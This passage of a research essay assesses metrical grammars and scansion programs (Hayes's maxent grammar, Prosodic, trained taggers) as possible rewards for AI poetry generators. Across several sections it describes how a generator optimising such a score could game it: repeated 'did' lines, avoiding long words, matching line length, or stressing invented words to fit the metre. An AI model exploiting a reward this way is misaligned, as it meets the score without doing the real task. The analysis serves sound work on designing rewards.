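The average log probability of a line from the *Sonnets* is −18.58 under the Shakespeare grammar, compared with −30.47 if every pattern is equally likely. The grammar makes a typical line about 146,000 times as probable as this baseline does. A grammar that had memorised the observed patterns would reach −7.33. To check for memorisation, the linguists fitted the weights on nine tenths of the lines and scored the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The unseen lines did not get significantly higher penalties.

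None of the 17 stress maximum constraints entered any of the eight grammars, because a stress maximum in a weak position combines two simpler faults, a rise in stress into the weak position and a fall out of it. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 lines have fault A and 500 have fault B. If the faults are independent, about 50 lines will have both. The fitted weights would then be about 2.2 for A, 4.6 for B and zero for the combination, even though a theorist who noticed how rare the combination was might propose a special rule against it. If only one line had both faults, the combination would get its own weight of about 3.9.

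Hayes and colleagues found that real stress maxima resemble the first case. Given the other constraints, the grammar usually predicted fewer stress maxima in weak positions than the poets wrote, so an extra penalty would have made the fit worse. They then favoured the rule by starting the search with stress maximum constraints already in place. The program added simpler constraints until none of the original ones was significant. The plain constraint against stress in a weak position and one against inversions that do not follow a major break explained most of the pattern.

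This is strong evidence that the stress maximum rule adds nothing to a description of these two poets' metre. The finding also matters for a reward function, because the simpler constraints penalise "Introduced grandfather to amuse friends" heavily (a score of 23.28), while the stress maximum rule allows it.

The program did much worse when it had to find its own constraints. About a third of those it found did not involve metrical positions, and the linguists suspect that it was learning the sound patterns of English together with the metre. A reward learned from verse without a linguist's list of constraints could have the same defect.

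### The gazelles line

Hayes and colleagues then scored 22 lines that earlier theorists had judged ill-formed, some invented and some by poets with unusual habits, such as Wyatt. The scores mostly look reasonable. For nine of the lines, the theorist had also supplied a similar line without the fault. The faulty line has the higher penalty in all nine pairs, with a median difference of 11.47. In one pair, the *fore-advised* line scores 15.39 and Shakespeare's *signifies* line scores 3.92.

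Comparisons between unrelated lines are much less reliable. Kiparsky invented "As gazelles leap a never-resting brook" as an example of a bad line, because *-zelles* has lexical stress in a weak position. Under the published weights, its penalty is 6.40, lower than the 7.49 for "Nor taste, nor smell, desire to be invited", from Sonnet 141.

| Fault | Weight | Gazelles line | Sonnet 141 line |
|---|---|---|---|
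| Stressed syllable in a weak position | 2.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in stress from strong to weak position within a word | 2.59 | 1 | 0 |
| No fall in stress from a strong position to the next weak one | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Phrase break in the middle of a foot | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Phrase break inside the line | 0.19 | 1 | 2 |
| Major break inside the line | 0.85 | 0 | 2 |
| Line runs on without a major break | 2.52 | 0 | 1 |
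| Extra syllable at the end | 2.61 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6.41 | 7.49 |

The total for the gazelles line differs from the published 6.40 only by rounding. Shakespeare's line has no stress in a weak position, yet it gets the higher penalty, so an optimizer would choose the gazelles line. The penalty on Shakespeare's line comes from two commas, an extra syllable and a sentence that continues into the next line, all of which are ordinary in English verse.

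The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. Shakespeare's "Thou dost love her" line has a penalty of 23.82, the highest in the *Sonnets*, which is more than the Shelley line's 21.20. Any cutoff therefore accepts bad lines, rejects some of Shakespeare's, or does both.

| Highest penalty allowed | Ill-formed lines accepted, of 22 | Example of a Shakespeare line rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | "By adding one thing to my purpose nothing" (7.55) |
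| 9 | 2 | "Pluck the keen teeth from the fierce tiger's jaws" (10.83) |
| 12 | 7 | "Makes black night beauteous, and her old face new" (15.14) |
| 17 | 17 | "Thou dost love her, because thou know'st I love her" (23.82) |
| 24 | 20 | none |

Hayes and colleagues consider the low penalty for the gazelles line the grammar's main weakness, and they traced it to their coding. The constraint against a rise in stress within a word has only three violations in the 2,141 lines of the *Sonnets*. The problem cases included "Weeds among weeds, or flowers with flowers gather'd", where the stress of *among* falls in a weak position. Without such lines, and another containing *methinks*, the penalty for the gazelles line rises above 20, as does the penalty for "To refuse Virtue in thy nakedness", which had been 8.36.

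If the other weights barely moved, the weight of the word-stress constraint must have risen from 2.59 to more than 16. This is plausible because only the three violations kept it low, and constraints with no violations in the original grammar have weights between about 10 and 21. The way the linguists coded a few lines therefore determined whether the grammar tolerated violations of this constraint or almost ruled them out.

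The change has a good linguistic justification, but it still patches a known loophole. Kiparsky published the gazelles line in 1975, so the linguists knew to check it. The patch also leaves other loopholes open. "As the pallet whereon it must expire", another of Kiparsky's bad lines, scores 9.92, less than Shakespeare's "Pluck" line. Stress falls from the first syllable of *pallet* to the second instead of rising, so the strengthened constraint does not apply.

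The lines metrists invent are also an easy test of the rules. Nearly all of them are grammatical English and close to real verse, because the inventor wants to isolate one fault. An optimizer need not stay close to real verse, and it can try many thousands of lines, while the metrists published only 22.

### Whose judgements the tests use

The 22 verdicts come mainly from the theorists whose rules they support. Fifteen of the lines are from Kiparsky's two papers, and many of the 87 candidate constraints are also his. A good match between the grammar and the list therefore partly reflects agreement between Kiparsky's rules and his own judgements of the lines.

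Hayes and colleagues chose not to consult modern readers, because they doubted that anyone alive shares Shakespeare's or Milton's intuitions. Most people first read these poets when they are too old to acquire a language natively, and they have also read much other verse, including other kinds of iambic pentameter. Sophisticated readers may let a theory they have studied influence what they hear. Hayes and colleagues thought it more promising to study living poets willing to answer questions about their own verse.

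This is a reasonable choice for historical linguistics, but a reward for generated poems needs to take account of modern readers' judgements, even where they differ from Shakespeare's. The published work also does not establish that the bad lines are worse than Shakespeare's most complex ones. When a referee suggested taking this for granted, Hayes and colleagues replied that the literature contained no such comparison. Their grammar penalises the four most complex lines in the *Sonnets* slightly more than the 22 bad lines, with average penalties of 17.7 and 15.6 respectively.

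### Tests based on the poets' own choices

Word order gives evidence that does not depend on a theorist's ear. In Sonnet 6 Shakespeare wrote "Make sweet some vial", where the normal order would be "Make some vial sweet". Youmans reasoned that poets mostly use unusual word order to improve the metre. If so, a good metrical grammar should give Shakespeare's version a lower penalty than the same words in normal order.

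Hayes and colleagues ran this test on 169 lines that Youmans had rewritten, leaving out changes that affected a rhyme. Under the grammar, Shakespeare's version had the lower penalty in 107 cases and the rewrite in 20. The remaining 42 were ties, including 26 pairs with identical stresses and breaks. Excluding ties, Shakespeare's version had the lower penalty in 84 per cent of pairs. Shakespeare's order lowered the penalty by 3.73 on average, and nearly half of the total improvement came from the constraint against stress in a weak position.

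This is better evidence than the list of bad lines, because the poet made the choice. It has two weaknesses. The program fitted the grammar's weights to data that included Shakespeare's versions, though the test on unseen lines suggests that this mattered little. The sample also contains only lines where Shakespeare departed from normal word order, so it leaves out those where he kept it even though an inversion would have lowered the penalty. Those lines would show how often he gave up metrical smoothness for something else. In some of the 20 exceptions, his motive seems to be emphasis, as in "So long lives this, and this gives life to thee".

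Hayes and colleagues also scored each poet's lines with the other poet's grammar. Each set of lines received significantly lower penalties from its own poet's grammar. Multiplying the published weights by the violation counts, also published, gives the size of the difference.

| Average penalty per line | Shakespeare grammar | Milton grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Lines from the *Sonnets* | 4.09 | 4.76 |
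| Lines from *Paradise Lost* | 5.61 | 4.63 |

$\log Z$ is almost the same for both grammars, 14.49 and 14.53, so the penalties are comparable. A typical line is about half as probable, or a little less, under the other poet's grammar. The differences are real but small compared with the range within each poet's work, where penalties run from near 0 to above 23. The Milton grammar barely separates the two poets, so as a reward it would give little reason to write like Milton instead of like Shakespeare.

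The Shakespeare grammar penalises Milton's lines more than Shakespeare's, and almost all of the 1.52 difference comes from phrasing rather than stress. Both grammars give nearly the same weight to a stress in a weak position, 2.94 and 2.95, and the two poets place stresses there about equally often. But 56 per cent of Milton's lines end without a major break, compared with 14 per cent of Shakespeare's, which accounts for 1.05 of the difference. Milton's more frequent pauses within the line account for another 0.42. A generator trained on the Shakespeare grammar would therefore learn to end phrases at line endings as well as to place stresses correctly, whether or not its programmer considered phrasing part of metre.

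### The average line and the best line

The average penalty of about 4.1 for a line of the *Sonnets*, which an optimizer would push towards 0, follows from the average log probability and $\log Z$:

$$-18.58 = -(\text{mean penalty}) - 14.49, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{mean penalty} = 18.58 - 14.49 = 4.09.$$

Adding up the weighted violations directly gives the same figure. Shakespeare put 1,233 stresses in weak positions in 2,141 lines, and these make up about 41 per cent of the total penalty. An optimizer whose reward is the negative of the penalty would remove all of them.

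The most probable lines are not the typical ones, as the example of a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of ten flips is ten heads, with a probability of 0.6 per cent. Any particular sequence with six heads is less likely, at 0.12 per cent, but there are 210 such sequences, so six heads come up about a quarter of the time. Sampling therefore usually produces a mixture of heads and tails, whereas choosing the most probable sequence always produces ten heads.

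A verse pattern with no violations has a probability of about 5 in 10 million, and one with a penalty of 4.09 is about 60 times less probable. Most of Shakespeare's lines still have moderately complex patterns, because there are so many more such patterns. A Shakespeare writing new sonnets would be sampling from the grammar's distribution, whereas reinforcement learning on the penalty score would favour the patterns with the lowest penalties.

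Maximizing the reward removes some of the most expressive lines. *The Roots of Shakespeare's "Rhythmical Italics" and of Formulas in Literary Verse* treats the inversion in Chaucer's "Strong was their wyn" as a rhetorical figure, but the Shakespeare grammar gives the opening stress a penalty of at least 2.94. The opening quatrain of Sonnet 129, which begins "The expense of spirit in a waste of shame", has the highest phrasing penalty of any quatrain in the *Sonnets*, 23.2. It is a breathless list of accusations against lust, in a sentence that keeps running over the line ends.

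A reward for matching Shakespeare's mixture could score batches of lines by how close their average penalty is to 4.09. This is easy to game, because a batch with half its lines at 0 and half at 8.18 would get full marks. Comparing the whole spread of penalties is safer, and comparing the frequency of each fault is safer still. Glaser's *TrochAIc* provides more than 100,000 scanned lines of eighteenth-century pentameter for comparison with AI verse, and these could serve as a target for that period.

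Another possibility is to reward each line for being unlike the model's other output:

$$r(L) = -\mathrm{penalty}(L) - \log \pi(L),$$

where $\pi(L)$ is the probability that the model writes a line with pattern $L$. A model that repeats one perfect pattern has $\pi(L) = 1$ and earns 0. A model that samples from the Shakespeare grammar earns $\log Z$, or 14.49, on every line, because a rarer pattern gains in the second term exactly what it loses in the first. No other distribution has a higher average.

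The KL penalty that many training set-ups already use can work in a similar way. For a reward equal to the negative penalty score, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(L) \propto \pi_0(L)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{penalty}(L)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the price of drift. If the starting model used all patterns equally and $\beta$ were 1, this would be exactly the Shakespeare grammar. With the value of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, and without rescaling the rewards, every penalty counts 25 times over. A line with a single fault of weight 1 would become about 70 billion times rarer relative to a perfect line. A real starting model also prefers some patterns already, so even a $\beta$ of 1 would not reproduce Shakespeare's mixture.

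Matching the distribution of metrical patterns would correct excessive regularity, but the grammar would still score only stresses and breaks, so nonsense with the right proportions of patterns would match as well as the *Sonnets* do. The frequencies also don't show where each departure belongs. A generator could run on in 14 per cent of its lines, as Shakespeare does, but spread those lines evenly through its poems instead of grouping them where the sense is breathless, as in Sonnet 129.

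## How far expert readers and scansion programs agree

Linguists marked the stresses by hand for the tests on Shakespeare and Milton. A reward function has to score far more lines than anyone could mark, so a program must supply both the stresses and the scansion. No program can match every expert reader, because they disagree with one another.

### Agreement between annotators

Hayes and colleagues published a full comparison of their two coders, Hayes and Shisko, who marked stress on a four-level scale. The two chose the same level for 88.7 per cent of 44,690 syllables. More than half of their disagreements were between the two highest levels, and for only 201 syllables, or 0.4 per cent, did one choose the lowest level and the other the highest. Going by the published counts, they agreed on whether a syllable had any stress at all in 97.0 per cent of cases.

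Raw percentages are flattering, because two people who marked stresses at random would still agree on about half the syllables. Annotation studies therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the stressed-or-stressless decision, $p_o$ is 0.970 and $p_e$ is 0.510, so kappa is 0.94. For all four levels it is 0.81.

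*Metrical Tagging in the Wild* (Haider, 2021) gives comparable figures for more varied verse, written between about 1600 and 1930. Three students of linguistics or literature read German and English poems silently, marked each syllable as metrically strong or weak, and grouped the syllables into feet. They also marked pauses and three degrees of spoken emphasis, which Haider calls main accents. To measure agreement, two annotators marked the same poems without seeing each other's work.

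| Kappa | German, by syllable | German, whole line | English, by syllable | English, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Feet | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pauses | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Main accents | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Each figure comes from only six to ten poems, so the gap between metre and main accents matters more than the exact values. The annotators agreed on metre partly because they knew how a regular form is supposed to go and used the pattern of the surrounding lines to settle doubtful syllables. For main accents, they had to decide how a person would naturally say the line, and their agreement on whole lines was much lower.

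A reward for metricality depends on the harder of these judgements because it compares the stresses of the language with the pattern of the metre. It therefore needs stresses that the annotator has not adjusted to fit the pattern. If everyone reads *PRIS-on* as *pris-ON* because the line is iambic, there is no misplaced stress to penalise.

### From syllables to whole lines

Small disagreements about syllables add up over a line. If two coders agree on each syllable with probability 0.887, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all ten syllables of a pentameter with probability $0.887^{10}$, or about 0.30. For the stressed-or-stressless decision, the probability of agreeing on the whole line is $0.970^{10}$, or about 0.74.

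These numbers are only illustrative, because the disagreements are not independent. Stress is relative, so a coder who raises one syllable will often lower its neighbour. Disagreements also cluster in lines with several doubtful words, which leaves more of the other lines in full agreement.

Evaluations of scansion programs show the effect because they often report results for both syllables and lines. *A Comparison of Feature-Based and Neural Scansion of Poetry* (Agirrezabal, Alegria and Hulden, 2017) compared two older programs that use hand-written rules, ZeuScansion and Scandroid, with taggers trained on scanned verse. Haider tested a trained tagger and Prosodic, a rule-based program from Stanford.

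| Program | Syllables correct | Lines correct if errors were independent | Lines actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeuScansion | 87% | 24% | 26% |
| Scandroid | 90% | 34% | 43% |
| Best English tagger of Agirrezabal and colleagues | 93% | 48% | 61% |
| Prosodic, in Haider's test | 85% | 20% | 44% |
| Haider's tagger | 96% | 63% | 83% |

The figures in the third column are based on an assumed ten syllables per line. Many of the lines are shorter, which explains part of the difference. The two studies also used different poems, so the table is not a ranking.

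Disagreement about syllables matters much more for a reward than for a linguist's description. The maxent grammars fitted to Hayes's markings and to Shisko's were very similar, because differences over single syllables average out across thousands of lines. But a reward scores one line at a time. Under the Shakespeare grammar, one disputed stress in a weak position adds 2.94 to a line's penalty, and the average penalty for a line in the *Sonnets* is 4.09. In a group of otherwise smooth lines, the disputed syllable would determine which line was rewarded most.

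### How a program scans a line

A rule-based program first looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary, which gives its syllables and their stresses. If a word is missing, the program uses a fallback, such as speech-synthesis software that predicts the pronunciation from the spelling. It then generates possible scansions and uses constraints to choose among them.

*Fletcher's Versification* names words of one syllable as the main problem in marking stress, because a dictionary doesn't show whether *have* or *thee* is prominent in a particular sentence. In Haider's German poems, nouns of one syllable were stressed 97 per cent of the time and articles 6 per cent, but modal verbs were stressed 73 per cent of the time and prepositions 27 per cent. A fixed rule for modal verbs or prepositions would therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time.

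A tagger instead learns from hand-scanned lines. It predicts the stress of each syllable from the syllables around it, and a final stage picks the most probable stress sequence for the whole line. When Agirrezabal and colleagues added word boundaries to their neural tagger's input, the share of English lines it scanned perfectly rose from 55 to 61 per cent. This fits Kiparsky's view that word boundaries matter to English metre.

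Taggers can also learn shortcuts. Haider trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, to name the metre of a line from its words. It did well on common metres such as iambic pentameter but failed on dactyls, anapaests and lines with inversions, and it seemed to rely mainly on the line's length. A model like this would be a poor reward, since a generator could score well with any text of about the right length.

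### Prosodic

Linguists use Prosodic more than most scansion programs because it can scan any text, including prose. Smith and Anttila (2025), in *Metrical Tension and Prose Cadence*, describe how it works. After looking up the words, it considers every way of labelling the syllables as strong or weak, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates for a line of ten syllables. It then counts how often each candidate violates a set of constraints. Smith and Anttila used five:

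- A strong position must not contain an unstressed syllable.
- A weak position must not contain a stressed syllable.
- A weak position must not contain the stressed syllable of a longer word.
- Two syllables of one word may share a position only if the first is stressed and light (roughly, short), as in *many*.
- Two syllables from different words may share only a weak position, and only if both are function words.

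Prosodic does not require its constraints to be ranked by importance. It discards a scansion if another does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, and it keeps the rest as viable. For "When forty winters shall besiege thy brow", the iambic scansion has no violations, so Prosodic discards the others, including the trochaic scansion, which has 13.

Two measures summarise the result. Metrical uncertainty is the number of viable scansions per syllable. Metrical tension is the number of violations per syllable, totalled over all the viable scansions. Smith and Anttila illustrate them with "Making a famine where abundance lies". The words up to *abundance* have four viable scansions and ten violations in total, while "famine where abundance lies" has one scansion and no violations. The difference comes from the initial inversion on *making*.

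The program is fast enough to use in training. Heuser, Falk and Anttila report in *Prosodic* that the current version processes all 2,155 lines of the *Sonnets* in about seven seconds on an ordinary Apple processor. In their examples, the number of viable scansions depends on the settings. "A horse, a horse, my kingdom for a horse!" has one viable scansion with five constraints and six with only two constraints.

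Accuracy is a bigger problem. In Haider's test on 64 English poems, Prosodic scanned 44 per cent of lines correctly. It miscounted the syllables in 27 per cent of lines, often because words like *hours* and *fire* can have one syllable or two. Leaving those lines out raises the figure to 61 per cent. A reward for iambic pentameter would avoid some of these errors, because the programmer can specify the metre in advance. But if the reward also requires exactly ten syllables, any miscount can make a good line fail.

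An optimizer could also exploit Prosodic's flexibility about stress. The program lists both a stressed and an unstressed form of *did*, and chooses between them when it scans a line. The word *did* repeated ten times therefore has a perfect iambic scansion, with every second *did* stressed, and its tension would be zero. Its uncertainty would be higher than that of a good pentameter, because the same string also fits a trochaic pattern, so a reward that used both measures would at least distinguish it from a good pentameter.

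### A geology book in perfect metre

A fragment of ordinary prose can pass on both measures. Smith and Anttila took the first and last ten syllables or so of thousands of sentences, including some from a geology book, *Rocks and Their Origins*. One fragment, "The capillary rise or spread of water", has a single viable scansion and no violations, the same result as "When forty winters shall besiege thy brow". A fragment from a soap-making manual, "infusorial earth of various kinds, silex, etc.", has 65 viable scansions with a total of 502 violations.

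| Position | 1 weak | 2 strong | 3 weak | 4 strong | 5 weak | 6 strong | 7 weak | 8 strong | 9 weak | 10 strong | extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geology phrase | the | CAP- | il- | LAR- | y | RISE | or | SPREAD | of | WA- | ter |

The scansion is correct, at least in American pronunciation, but British speakers usually stress the second syllable of *capillary*, which puts a stress in weak position 3. This false acceptance isn't a bug, because the phrase does fit the metre as Americans say it. The perfect score shows that metre has little to do with whether a sentence is poetry.

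Prosodic can still separate verse from prose on average. In *Phonological and metrical variation across genres*, Anttila and Heuser took 500 lines of verse from each of nine English and nine Finnish authors, and 500 lines of prose from each of the ten who also wrote prose. They removed the punctuation and cut everything into five-word lines, so that neither line length nor layout could reveal which lines were verse. They tested which violations predicted whether a line came from verse or prose.

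In English, a stressed syllable of a longer word in a weak position was strong evidence of prose, while an unstressed syllable in a strong position or a pair of neighbouring stresses was strong evidence of verse. A reward that penalises every violation would therefore discourage some patterns that are more common in English verse than in prose. In Finnish, unstressed syllables in strong positions were evidence of prose and stressed syllables in weak positions had no significant effect, so the right penalties depend on the language.

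*Metrical uncertainty* (de la Fuente, Nick and Anttila, 2023) found that uncertainty separates the *Sonnets* from Shakespeare's play *Richard II*, and both from prose. These differences are between large samples, so they do not show how often the program would classify a single line correctly. Each text also varies a lot internally. Among the sonnets, the variance in the number of viable scansions ranged from 0.42 in the most uniform to 35.64 in the least.

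Word length also affects the scores. In Smith and Anttila's data, tension rose by 0.98 when the average word was one syllable longer. The effect they were looking for was much smaller, with tension only 0.11 higher at the beginning of a sentence than at the end. Two of their five constraints apply only to words of more than one syllable, so a generator could lower its tension just by avoiding long words, even if that produced the lines of "ten low words" that Pope called dull.

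### Recent systems for Russian and Ottoman verse

Scansion is easier in some languages. Agirrezabal and colleagues' best tagger scanned 91 per cent of lines correctly in Spanish Golden Age sonnets, compared with 61 per cent in English. *Automatic Metrical Scansion of Galician Poetry* (Ruiz Fabo, 2026) reports 88 per cent for a rule-based program on lines not used in its development.

*Automated Evaluation of Meter and Rhyme in Russian Generative and Human-Authored Poetry* (Koziev, 2025) describes a tool built to grade verse and filter training data. It gives a poem a "technicality" score from 0 to 1 for metre and rhyme. Many Russian words allow more than one stress, and the tool picks whichever fits the metre best. It can do the same for words it does not recognise. This is sensible when a competent poet wrote the line, since the metre is then good evidence of the intended pronunciation,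 but it is risky when a generator is optimised for a high score, because the tool could stress an invented word wherever the metre needs it. Koziev gives no figure for how often the tool places stresses correctly.

Ottoman court poetry uses *aruz*, a metre based on long and short syllables instead of stress. Poets stretched, shortened and linked syllables to fit the metre, and modern Turkish spelling leaves out the vowel lengths the metre depends on. Tiryaki (2026), in *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry*, found no public set of scanned lines for testing a program, and so used Claude Opus 5.5, ChatGPT 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate lines. Tiryaki gave the models scholarly texts with the vowel lengths marked, the correct metre, written guidelines and worked examples.

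Any two of the models agreed closely on syllables, with kappas between 0.96 and 0.98, but scanned only 66 to 79 per cent of whole lines identically. Whole-line agreement is a strict test, since one different label for a lengthened syllable makes the line count as a disagreement, but the figure is still low for annotators that already had the metre. Tiryaki, who reads aruz, decided the 22 lines out of 500 on which no two valid answers matched. Tiryaki also checked 200 of the lines that the models had settled and accepted 95.5 per cent of them. The rest were mostly or entirely errors that at least two models had shared.

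Tiryaki's own program works from the modern spelling without being told the metre. It considers several possible older spellings of each word and chooses the spelling, the linking and the scansion together. It scanned 77.6 per cent of the test lines perfectly, compared with 63.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same task and 26.8 per cent for an earlier rule-based method. The program identified the metre of 99.9 per cent of poems, which is a much easier problem than working out how each line fits the metre.

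### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Haider examined the German poems with lower agreement on feet. In those with a kappa of around 0.8, the disagreements came mostly from annotators misapplying the guidelines. Fourteen poems had a kappa below 0.6. In some of these an annotator had missed the poem's overall pattern, but others allow more than one good answer. In Schiller's ballad "Die Bürgschaft", for example, both readings have the same strong and weak syllables, but the lines divide equally well into weak–strong–weak feet or into an iamb followed by weak–weak–strong feet.

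According to Agirrezabal and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the roughly 1,100 lines in *For Better For Verse*, a teaching collection at the University of Virginia, have two or more accepted scansions. For some lines, the collection's editors also distinguish the metre from a more natural reading, which tends to keep inversions and neighbouring stresses. A researcher who wants one correct answer per line has to choose between the two, and Haider usually chose the metre.

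Ambiguity does not explain most of the programs' errors. Agirrezabal and colleagues' best tagger got 39 per cent of English lines wrong. Even if those included every ambiguous line, the unambiguous lines it got wrong would still make up more than a quarter of the collection.

High accuracy can also hide legitimate disagreement. Haider's tagger predicted German feet with 93 per cent accuracy when it learned all the features together, although human annotators often disagreed about the feet. Haider found this curious, but the tagger probably learned the conventions of the person who made the final corrections. Its consistency is useful in a reward, but a generator trained on it would apply one editor's preference as a rule.

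### Performance and taste

Reuven Tsur would not expect any program to settle these cases. His essay on the Stanford Humanities Center page begins with a line from *Paradise Lost*, "And sat as Princes, whom the supreme King". In the usual pronunciation, the stress of *supreme* falls on the ninth position, which is metrically weak. Henry Todd, who edited Milton in 1809, wanted the line to end with two heavy stresses, *suPREME KING*, because he thought they sounded more dignified. Youmans argued in 1989 that Todd was almost certainly mistaken and that Milton meant *SUpreme*, because *suPREME* would break one of Kiparsky's rules.

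Here again the theory can't be refuted, because Milton's pronunciation of the word is inferred from the rule itself. Tsur points out that *supreme* occurs 22 times in *Paradise Lost* and starts in a strong position only twice, which suggests that Milton normally stressed the second syllable. But he may still have stressed the first syllable in this line, because English speakers do move a stress back before another stress. A program has to either allow this shift or not, and the line comes out as smooth if it does and seriously faulty if it doesn't.

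Tsur considers a line metrical if a performer can make its metre and its natural stresses audible at the same time. Recordings show that skilled readers attempt this even when they don't have to. In "own bright eyes", from Shakespeare's *Sonnets*, a reader could easily weaken *bright*, but the Marlowe Society's recording gives all three words equal weight and separates them clearly. Tsur compares Donne's "behold God" with two invented variants, "be old God" and "see old God". All three put a stress in a weak position, and each is easier to perform than the one before. Theorists draw the boundary between metrical and unmetrical lines at different points on this scale. Tsur thinks no point is correct, and that the limit depends on what a given performer is willing or able to do.

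This is a good argument against a fixed boundary but a weaker one against scoring. If some lines are harder to perform than others, a program could try to estimate the difficulty from the text, much as a penalty score does. That estimate would not establish how much difficulty is too much, or whether the effort is worthwhile.

The philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) argues more generally that no list of ordinary features is ever enough to guarantee that an aesthetic term, such as *graceful* or *delicate*, applies. One of its examples is regular metre, which can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. The features matter, and a critic can point to them, but the reader still has to look at the particular work. If Sibley is right, adding more features to a reward function will never be enough to guarantee beauty, however carefully the programmer chooses them.

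Generative metrists can reply that metricality is much narrower than beauty. "The capillary rise or spread of water" is metrical whether or not anyone enjoys it. A poet's lines can also follow rules the poet would not have recognised, as *Iambic Pentameter as Chicken Sexing* argues Shakespeare's did. Sibley's argument therefore does not apply to a reward for metre alone, but it does apply once someone uses that reward to get better poems. Even then, a metrical rule may serve as a filter, since Sibley allowed that some features can rule out an aesthetic term.

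Koziev's data give some idea of how well formal correctness predicts which poems experts prefer. Experts compared pairs of Russian poems written to the same prompt and chose the better one, judging coherence, grammar, relevance and poetic quality as well as form. In the first session, with 3,080 pairs and models of very different ability, the winners had an average technicality score of 0.66 and the losers 0.39. Choosing the poem with the higher score matched the experts' choices with a kappa of 0.38. In the second session, with 795 pairs of more similar quality, kappa fell to 0.18, which means agreement on roughly 59 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. After some training, nearly all of an optimizer's candidates scan well, so choosing between them soon resembles the second session.

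## Experiments that train generators on rules of verse form

A scansion program becomes a reward or a filter once its output affects which lines a generator produces. Researchers have mostly tried this with rules much simpler than Kiparsky's. No experiment appears to have trained generators on rival theories of English scansion and compared the resulting verse. The existing experiments use a strict iambic pattern, rhyme, or the tone and metre rules of other languages.

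The experiments also differ in how strongly they optimize. Some researchers only filter the output, discarding or rewriting what is weak and leaving the model unchanged. Others fine-tune the model on the poems that score best or train it with reinforcement learning.

### A professor's ratings of machine sonnets

*Deep-speare* (Lau, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) is one of the older experiments but still the most informative about English metre. It trained a small neural network on 2,685 sonnets. The network's metre component learned to match the letters of a line to a strictly alternating stress pattern, with no inversions allowed. For each new line, the system generated ten candidates and strongly favoured those that fitted the pattern best, which is close to best-of-ten sampling. It also resampled the last word of a line until a learned similarity score indicated a rhyme.

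A professor of English literature, who was one of the researchers, rated 120 quatrains from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Thirty came from each of these four sources:

| Source | Metre | Rhyme | Readability | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | 4.00 | 1.57 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Improved language model | 4.07 | 1.53 | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Improved model with metre and rhyme components | 4.10 | 4.43 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
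| Human poets | 3.87 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 4.37 |

The full system scored higher than the poets on metre and rhyme but far lower on readability and emotion. Lau and colleagues were not surprised by the poets' lower marks for metre, and point out that poets regularly break formal rules for effect.

The rhyme component made a large difference, but the metre component made almost none, because a plain language model had already learned the metre from the sonnets. Readability fell by 0.40 when the two components were added, which Lau and colleagues took as evidence that their focus on form had hurt the poems. Based on the published standard deviations, the fall is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. It also depends on one reader's taste.

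Ordinary readers, recruited as crowd workers, saw a machine quatrain beside a human one and guessed which was human. They were right 74 per cent of the time with the basic model and 53 per cent with the full system, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Removing the metre component left the figure at 53 per cent, so the workers were apparently judging by rhyme and ignoring metre. A developer who relied on their judgements would have concluded that the poems were nearly as good as human verse.

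### Filters and repeated attempts

Modern language models can use the results of a rule-based check to revise their verse. For *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) built a program that checks Greek rhymes by finding each word's stressed vowel from its written accent and comparing the words' sounds from that vowel onward. A language model writes a poem with a requested rhyme type, the program lists the errors, and the model tries again, up to 15 times.

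On 26 test prompts, Claude 3.7 produced one valid poem without the program's feedback and 19 with it. GPT-4o went from none to 11 and Claude 4.5 from none to nine. All three models are now out of date, so their failure rates without feedback are weak evidence about current models. With feedback, Claude 3.7 always succeeded with basic rhymes, but no model ever produced a valid poem when the prompt combined three special features.

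"Valid" here means that the poem passes the same program that gave the feedback, and the published results include no readers' opinions of the poems. The program can also be stricter than a reader. When the prompt asked for a "pure" rhyme, Claude 3.7 offered *skliró* and *thisavró*, which also share the consonant before the stressed vowel. The program classed this as a "rich" rhyme and rejected it, so the model had to find a pair that shared fewer sounds.

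*Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026), a tool that helps people revise classical Chinese poems, enforces rhyme more strictly than tone. It rejects any candidate that breaks the rhyme and tries again for up to three rounds. For the pattern of tones, it prefers candidates with at most two mismatches, but it can return a worse one with a warning, so the writer can decide whether the line is worth the irregularity. A similar arrangement for English could keep a metre rule from rejecting irregular lines like Keats's "How many bards gild the lapses of time".

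*Chandomitra* (2025), a study of Sanskrit verse, tested constrained decoding, the strictest kind of filter, which works within the line by blocking any continuation that would break the metre. More than 99 per cent of the resulting verses were metrically valid, compared with about 31 per cent for GPT-4o. But a fine-tuned model without the constraint followed the requested meaning better, and human evaluators thought it also captured the poetic aspects better. This may be because the constraint can block the word that best fits the meaning, so the decoder has to continue from a less suitable one.

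### Fine-tuning on selected poems

Chinese *ci* poems follow tune patterns, which fix the length of each line, the tone class of most syllables (level or oblique) and the position of the rhymes. A pattern can have up to 15 accepted variants. Qu, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *PoeTone*, scored each poem against every variant $v$ and kept the best result:

$$S = \max_v \left(0.4\, S_{\text{structure}}^{(v)} + 0.3\, S_{\text{tone}}^{(v)} + 0.3\, S_{\text{rhyme}}^{(v)}\right)$$

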